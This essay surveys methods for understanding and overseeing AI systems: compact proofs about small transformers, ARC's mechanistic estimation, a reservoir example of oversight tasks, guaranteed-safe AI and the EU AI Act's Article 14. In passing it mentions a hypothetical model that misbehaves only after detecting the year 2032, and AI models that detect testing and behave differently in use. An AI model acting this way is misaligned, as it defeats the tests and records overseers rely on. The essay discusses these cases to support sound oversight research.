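Nobody can yet say exactly what would make a description of a large model's activity correct. For a small network, researchers can ask how often it does its task correctly, a question with an exact answer. They can then prove an answer and see how much shorter the proof becomes when it uses an account of how the network works.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, no MLP layers, and about 8,300 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs.

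### How the networks find the largest number

The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The network then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and the strongest one becomes the answer. For the input 17, 30, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest. Even for 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 53 percent.

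The account doesn't fully hold for numbers below about 7, where the copying is unreliable. This matters little, since only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly affects accuracy. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

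Each proof establishes a lower bound on the percentage of inputs that a particular network gets right. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This requires no understanding of how the network works and gives the exact accuracy, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion cases.

A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. Take the input 17, 30, 41, 25. The network predicts from the last position, so the proof keeps the 25 there. The 17 and the 30 can draw attention away from the 41, but a mixture of them can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right when 17 fills both places and when 30 fills both places, it is also right on the mixture. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or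 262,144. An input counts as wrong unless the proof confirms that the network is right on all of its simpler versions.

Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it. If every other number is well below the largest, these proofs can treat the others together and assume the worst about their effect.

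| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| One that uses only a standard approximation for part of the network | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The team tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them shorter than the cubic proof. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and tended to rely on more understanding, which the team measured by how few quantities were left unexplained and had to be checked. That number was about a billion for brute force, about 16,000 for the cubic proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter proofs. The Riemann proof became shorter in a similar way, when people and Claude reorganized its argument.

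Among proofs of similar length, the bound was better when the account fitted the network more closely. For example, some of the short proofs treat attention as following a single simple pattern, and they gave better bounds for networks that followed it more closely. In the clearest group, this fit explained 41 percent of the variation. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from one toy task and from strategies the same team designed around one account. The team also says the proofs taught it nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

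An incorrect account can lead to a weak bound but not a false one, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how researchers found it. A tight bound is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple.

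### The modular addition network

The best-known explanation of a small network came a year before these proofs. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network uses a method similar to adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

1. It turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine.
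2. It multiplies these sines and cosines together. By the usual trigonometric identities, this gives the sine and cosine of the two angles added together.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The right answer has a difference of zero and gets the highest possible score, 1.

One set of angles is not enough, because some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The network uses five sets, and the hands of the clock turn at a different speed in each. Different wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one in each set, so only the right answer scores high in all five.

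Nanda and colleagues supported this account with interventions, such as removing the parts of the computation that it does not mention, but they did not prove a bound. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues proved one for networks trained on group operations, a broader family of tasks that includes this kind of addition. Their proof ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. When they used only earlier researchers' explanations of such networks, they couldn't obtain a useful bound, although experiments had seemed to support those explanations.

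Nanda's account also did not fully explain how the MLP layer does the multiplication. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues later explained this for a related network, where each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve.

### Why small errors accumulate

A stall might earn $100 every day, from ice cream when it is sunny and from umbrellas when it rains. But someone who works out the worst case for each product separately can guarantee only $0, because this assumes rain for the ice cream and sun for the umbrellas on the same day.

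A short proof has the same flaw when it combines the worst case for one part of a network with an incompatible worst case for another. The averaging trick in the table above partly corrects this when one part depends mainly on something both parts share, as umbrella sales depend on the weather. The proof moves the average effect of the shared factor into the calculation for the other part. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

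The trick works only if somebody has noticed the pattern, but part of a trained network looks like noise. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is usually around 10 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total as large as 100.

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They call this "compounding structureless errors". They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, so more research might not solve the problem. A network with more layers has more places for errors to compound.

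### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is pursuing an alternative without the guarantee. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 100 errors above, a heuristic argument would give about 10.

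Mathematicians already reason this way about primes. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. Treating "p is prime" and "p + 2 is prime" as unrelated gives a first estimate that both hold for about 0.23 percent of numbers. This estimate can be improved by correcting for how the two are related. If p is odd, p + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. If p is not a multiple of 3, p + 2 is more likely to be a multiple of 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. Similar corrections for larger primes bring the estimate to about 0.31 percent, and each correction makes it more accurate, though none amounts to a proof.

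Such an estimate also differs from one made by sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52 percent. Someone who presumes that the numbers are unrelated and that half of them have an even number would apply the results only to the 1,000 numbers checked. The estimate would then be about 50.000002 percent, which is much closer to the truth.

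ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it does not rely on the assumption that a model's unseen behavior resembles its observed behavior. Winer admits that ARC has no precise definition of the term. ARC rules out this assumption because a model might behave well on every input people test and badly on another. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

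Few methods estimate a network's overall accuracy better than sampling. Testing one of the four-number networks on 10,000 random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points. But if a failure occurs on one input in a million, 10,000 tests will miss it 99 percent of the time. A proof that a network is right on at least 95.3 percent of inputs doesn't rule out such a failure either.

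The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, roughly, for any amount of computing, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as random sampling if it gets suitable advice about the network's structure.

### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

Even tiny trained networks are a difficult test of this idea. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The center counts a network as explained only when the explanation yields a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

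The smallest network has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input, and gives the wrong answer on about one in 13,000 inputs. The researchers divided its possible inputs into six regions, each with a simple formula for the output, and derived the error rate from the formulas. The explanation required about 40 bits of information about the parameters, which is plausibly no more than training had to determine, so it counts as a full understanding by the center's standard.

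One network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Even a network this small has too many regions for this approach to count as an adequate explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The researchers did not succeed with a network of 432 parameters that identifies the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. Five of its 16 neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one recent number is left out. Comparing these can help find the answer. In the list 3, 9, 5, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, so 7 is the second largest. The researchers also built a network by hand that uses this method and is right 99 percent of the time.

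But most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. They also had no way to track the approximation errors. They understood some of what the network does, but could not turn this into a competitive estimate of how often it is right.

### Large networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. The network's parameters, or weights, are random, but the method uses their actual values.

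A single neuron shows the basic idea. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs positive inputs unchanged and 0 otherwise. A short calculation gives an average output of 0.399, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the total roughly follows a bell curve. The method therefore describes each layer by its averages and the relations between pairs of neurons, and adds terms called cumulants to account for departures from the bell curve.

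In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of fixed depth, sampling takes longer than their method to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the target error is small enough. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial. In experiments with the more usual kind of neuron described above, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the calculations that sampling did. It often took more actual time, which the team attributes to unoptimized code.

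The method did even better on rare events. It could sometimes estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 30 percent, using about as much computing as 10,000 samples would need. That many samples would almost always include no examples of the event.

Depth is a serious obstacle because departures from a bell curve become harder to track with each layer. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited people to improve the method and allowed any approach, including sampling. The networks in the first main round had 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries in that round were mostly variations of sampling. The organizers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, a shape that suits ARC's method better.

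At that size, about 16.8 million parameters, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* beating sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's combined measure of error and computation. 504aldo was then in around tenth place and had Claude write all the code. One large improvement came from a rule that estimates part of the fourth-order terms using one number per layer, fitted on eight example networks. Nobody has explained why the rule works, so an estimator can be accurate without being fully understood. This one also relies partly on the kind of extrapolation from examples that ARC wants to avoid.

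Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues' *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026) reported on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling. They had found methods that beat sampling on several kinds of problem, including estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, that mechanistic methods can at least match sampling, is still a conjecture.

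### What trained models add

These methods handle random networks with 16.8 million parameters more easily than a trained network with 432, because training creates specific relations among neurons that a method built for random weights will miss. ARC has made some progress on trained two-layer networks. For larger ones, it plans to observe training, record each new structure as it appears, and give that record to the estimator as advice, but it doesn't yet have a complete method for doing this. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to find such structure and use it.

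There is also a theoretical reason to watch training instead of examining only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them after training would be hopeless.

Another difficulty is describing the inputs. Gross and colleagues could assume that every list of four numbers was equally likely, but nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. ARC would estimate the mix of requests from examples while still analyzing the model mechanistically. Winer justifies this difference by arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the requests that way. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

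Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and Christiano thinks this is very likely right. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior by training, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. *Returning to ARC* gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

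## What different oversight tasks require

An estimate of how often a network fails helps people decide whether to use it. But people who oversee AI also have to judge particular results and actions, and sometimes predict how a system will behave in untested conditions. These tasks differ in how much people can settle by checking the steps, and in what they need to understand.

### Four tasks on one river

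Suppose an AI system controls two reservoirs, on the north and south branches of a river that join above a town. The channel through the town can carry 250 cubic meters of water per second.

One task is *accepting a result*. Engineers ask whether they can safely lower the north reservoir by 2 meters in a day. The system answers that the reservoir covers 5 square kilometers, so they would have to release 10 million cubic meters, or 116 per second. Another 80 per second flows in, so the total release is 196, which is below the limit of 250. Every step is correct, but the south branch is carrying another 90 cubic meters per second, so 286 would reach the town and flood it. The calculation covers only one branch, much as Lean code can prove a different theorem from the one people meant. An engineer who knew the river would notice the missing branch.

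Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes a way to make such gaps easier to find. Researchers would publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and joins them with links such as "supports" or "contradicts". Reviewers could then check one link at a time without first reconstructing the argument from prose. If the diagram listed the assumption that only the north branch matters, reviewers could easily question it. But somebody has to notice an assumption before writing it down, and Ma acknowledges that dividing up an argument takes expert judgment. Outside mathematics, the aim is to make arguments easier to inspect, not to prove them with deductive certainty.

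Another task is *approving an action*. A duty officer must approve every release of water, and may allow up to 150 cubic meters per second from either reservoir. At 9:00 the officer approves 140 from the north reservoir, and at noon 130 from the south. Water takes five hours to reach the town from the north and two from the south, so both releases arrive at 14:00 and the town gets 270. An officer who knew the travel times would have refused the second request. An overseer in MONA needs similar foresight, because they approve or reject each step based on what it is likely to lead to.

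*Certifying the system for use* means vouching for decisions it has not made yet. The engineers replay 1,000 recorded storms, check every decision and find no mistakes. A test of this size can easily miss a rare failure, and the replays may also leave out some conditions entirely. Suppose the system treats a missing gauge reading as zero, but the engineers used only complete records. Someone who knew how the system handles missing readings would test it with broken gauges, which could reveal more than replaying another 1,000 ordinary storms.

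The hardest task is *predicting behavior in new conditions*. If a wildfire burns the hills, the damaged soil will absorb much less rain and the reservoirs will fill faster. The system will then open the gates too late if it estimates incoming water from rainfall, but it will adapt if it goes by how fast the reservoirs are rising. Both methods led to the same decisions in past storms, so checking those decisions can't reveal which one the system uses, but looking inside the system might.

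To accept a result or approve an action in this case, people mainly need to understand the river. Once somebody has noticed the problem, a simple program can check for it by adding up the branches and arrival times. To certify the system or predict its behavior, people also need to know something about how the system works.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers think checked guarantees could be enough if people specify correctly what they want. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI should run only with a proof that it meets human requirements. Finding the proof may take a superintelligent system, but a small program can check it, so nobody has to understand or trust the system that found it. They also wanted hardware that cannot run code without a valid proof.

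David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

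For the reservoirs, the world model would describe how rain, gates and channels determine the flow, and the specification would require the flow in the town to stay below 250. The proof would cover every storm possible in the model, including storms unlike any on record. It could also establish a probability, for example that the yearly flood risk is below one in a million. People would still have to understand the world model and the specification, but experts can read and criticize both much more easily than a neural network.

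Now that AI has written the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the objection that nobody could produce proofs on the necessary scale is weaker than it was in 2023. But proofs about trained networks are still difficult, as Gross and colleagues found with very small ones. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to get around this by having AI rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code.

Harm in the physical world is harder to specify. The flow through a town is a single number, but a release far below 250 could still sweep away people camping on a gravel bank. The engineers can add rules about how fast the water may rise, about fish eggs, and about polluted mud behind the dam, and still not have a definition of harm. For a system that answers chemistry questions, the harm may depend on what someone does with an answer months later, so the world model would have to include that person.

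Some goals have no single correct specification. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Suppose 80 percent of one group of loan applicants would repay, and 50 percent of another. A lender that approves exactly the people who would repay will approve the two groups at different rates. To make the rates equal, it has to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. A proof can show that a system meets one of these definitions, but people have to choose which definition it should meet.

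Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that a proof about the physical world is about a simplified model of it. If a landslide narrows the channel, the proof still holds for the model, but the town floods. Defenders can reply that sensors should keep checking the model against reality and the system should switch to a safe fallback when the two diverge. This works for a machine that can safely stop, but a reservoir in a storm may have no safe fallback, because closing the gates can let water rise over the dam and opening them can flood the town. Guarantees therefore seem most promising for narrow systems, where a few measurable quantities capture the harm people want to prevent.

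### Conditions nobody listed

Cases like the wildfire lead others to insist on understanding. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything relevant to whether its results are justified. It is *essentially* opaque if no human could ever know all of this. Humphreys observed that people understood older scientific models by dividing them into steps that were acceptable individually and in combination. Long computer simulations don't allow this, because nobody can follow all the steps.

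Humphreys's account supports an argument for understanding, though he did not conclude that people should stop using simulations. A guarantee covers the conditions in its world model, and a test record covers conditions like those in the tests. To judge a system in conditions that neither covers, people have to know why it works, so they can tell whether the reason still applies.

However, human comprehension is limited. *Truth Without Comprehension* gives the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The informal argument fills a few hundred pages, but the formal proof takes hundreds of millions of basic steps. At 1,000 steps an hour, one person would need about 150 years of full-time work to check 300 million. The paper proposes that every proof should have at least one version that fits a given reader's time and ability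 and stays close enough in meaning to the original. But nobody has a standard measure of how much meaning a shorter version loses, and the paper accepts that some proofs may have no suitable version, which would leave part of mathematics beyond human understanding.

This is a strong reason not to require people to understand an entire system. It matters less for the reservoirs, where the engineers only need to know whether the system relies on rainfall or on the water level. But they would look for that fact only if they had already thought of the wildfire. People who haven't foreseen the conditions don't know which part of the system to study.

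### What a group can know

Perhaps a group can understand a whole system when no individual can. The best-studied case is the classification of finite simple groups, which *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) examines. More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which runs to between 5,000 and 15,000 pages, and no individual has read it all. Daniel Gorenstein, whose 16-step plan guided much of the work, admitted in a review that he had not read one contributor's argument in complete detail. He later said that the referee couldn't follow it either.

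The paper distinguishes three meanings of the claim that group theorists know the proof. The first is that each of them knows it, which is false. The second is that the community is a single agent that knows it, which the paper rejects because the community is too loosely organized. The third, which the paper defends, is that individuals know different parts, a few know how the parts fit together, and between them they know the whole. In the same way, NASA can know how to build a space shuttle even though no single employee does.

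This kind of knowledge has weaknesses. In 1981 Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but it had several gaps. Two other mathematicians filled the largest in 2004, with more than 1,000 pages of work. The proof also contained many small errors that experts expected to be able to fix, so confidence in it depended on those experts being available. As they retire or die, the community may lose the ability to repair or explain the proof. To prevent this, mathematicians have been writing a shorter, better organized version, and eight of an expected eleven volumes had appeared by 2021.

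Mathematicians were confident that no simple group was missing partly because they thought that, with so many people looking, somebody would have found it. This is reasonable if people really are looking and would report what they found. But when a colleague asked John Thompson, one of the leading contributors, whether he thought he could find a missing group if he knew that one existed, he said, "absolutely not. No chance". Axiom's formal proof means the theorem now depends less on such judgments, but it doesn't preserve the experts' understanding.

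A group can know how a proof works when no member does, but it can't always use that knowledge. Suppose a hydrologist knows that burned soil absorbs less rain, and a software engineer knows that the reservoir system relies on rainfall. Between them they know enough to predict the system's failure after a fire, but nobody will predict it until one of them tells the other. A group that oversees a complex system therefore needs people whose job is to connect what the specialists know.

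### Trust from a record of reliability

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting a process they cannot understand. On their view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, a simulation's results deserve trust if a reliable process produced them. They give four kinds of evidence for reliability: tests of the program and its results, agreement among different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. In a 2025 chapter, *Beyond transparency*, Durán extended this view to machine learning.

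Medicine offers good support for the view that trust does not always require understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and careful trials can justify using a drug whose mechanism is unknown. People also trust their eyesight without knowing how the brain processes images. If trust always required understanding, people could justify few of their beliefs.

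But a record is evidence only about conditions similar to those it covers. A thousand storms without a mistake are weak evidence about storms after the wildfire, for which there is no record. Aspirin works the same way in a trial as at home, but some AI models can detect when researchers are testing them and may behave differently in use. An update can also make an old record less relevant, and Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often testers should repeat their work after such changes.

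Durán and Formanek can reply that reliability always means reliability within some range of conditions, and that experts should help judge that range. This seems right, but the experts must know which changes matter. For example, someone needs to know a little about how the water and the reservoir system behave to see that rain on burned hills is a new condition for the system but rain on a Tuesday is not. Reliabilism shows that people can often do without a complete explanation, but they still need enough understanding to recognize when a system's past record no longer applies.

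### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires overseers to have some understanding. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether, for example, a hiring decision was unfair. The law's high-risk category includes software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps keep critical infrastructure safe.

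The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. All this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

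The required understanding is fairly modest. An overseer can know that a system is unreliable for applicants with foreign degrees without knowing how it calculates their scores. The Commission's 2021 proposal, as quoted in the *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), went further and said that overseers should "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final law requires them to "properly" understand the "relevant" ones. Article 14 also requires a check of individual outputs, but only for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can make exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

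Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The first date was originally August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 8, lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance has been harder than expected.

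These standards matter because the law presumes that a company following an official one meets the corresponding requirement. By October 2026 only one was ready, and it covered quality management. Part 3 of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed by Germany's standards body, DIN, is a draft on human oversight. Its public comment period ended on October 7. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness about how such standards are developed.

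The Commission has not yet published its guidance on what the high-risk requirements mean. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) mainly concern which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the draft to mean that a system stays in the high-risk category if the person added to oversee it can't actually overturn its output, while the law firm Arthur Cox takes it to mean that human involvement has no effect on the category at all. On either reading, a company cannot avoid the rules by having someone with no power to change decisions sign off on each one.

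Scholars mostly agree that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer need not take part in every decision but must be able to intervene, and that a person can be a required part of every decision and still provide no real oversight. The checklist for recruitment software in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether oversight happens after each critical step or only at the end, so it treats both as possible designs.

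Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Melanie Fink, who organizes the requirements for oversight around the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. Fink warns that officials may be formally responsible for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence. She also says that people are not good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but can give those affected a hearing. If that is right, adding a person to check each output may do little to catch mistakes.

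It is also unclear how to show that an overseer understands enough. Langer and colleagues compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists, but a company could pass without its overseers understanding much. An auditor could instead test whether overseers notice bad outputs and correctly override them. For the reservoirs, an auditor could give duty officers 100 requests, ten of them dangerous, and count how many dangerous and how many safe requests they refuse.

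Such a test is better evidence of effective oversight, but it is expensive and its results may not apply to another workplace. It also measures the officers' reliability more directly than their understanding, so it has the same weakness as any other record. Officers who pass a test on ordinary storms might still approve the wrong release after a wildfire, unless the auditor included one in the test.
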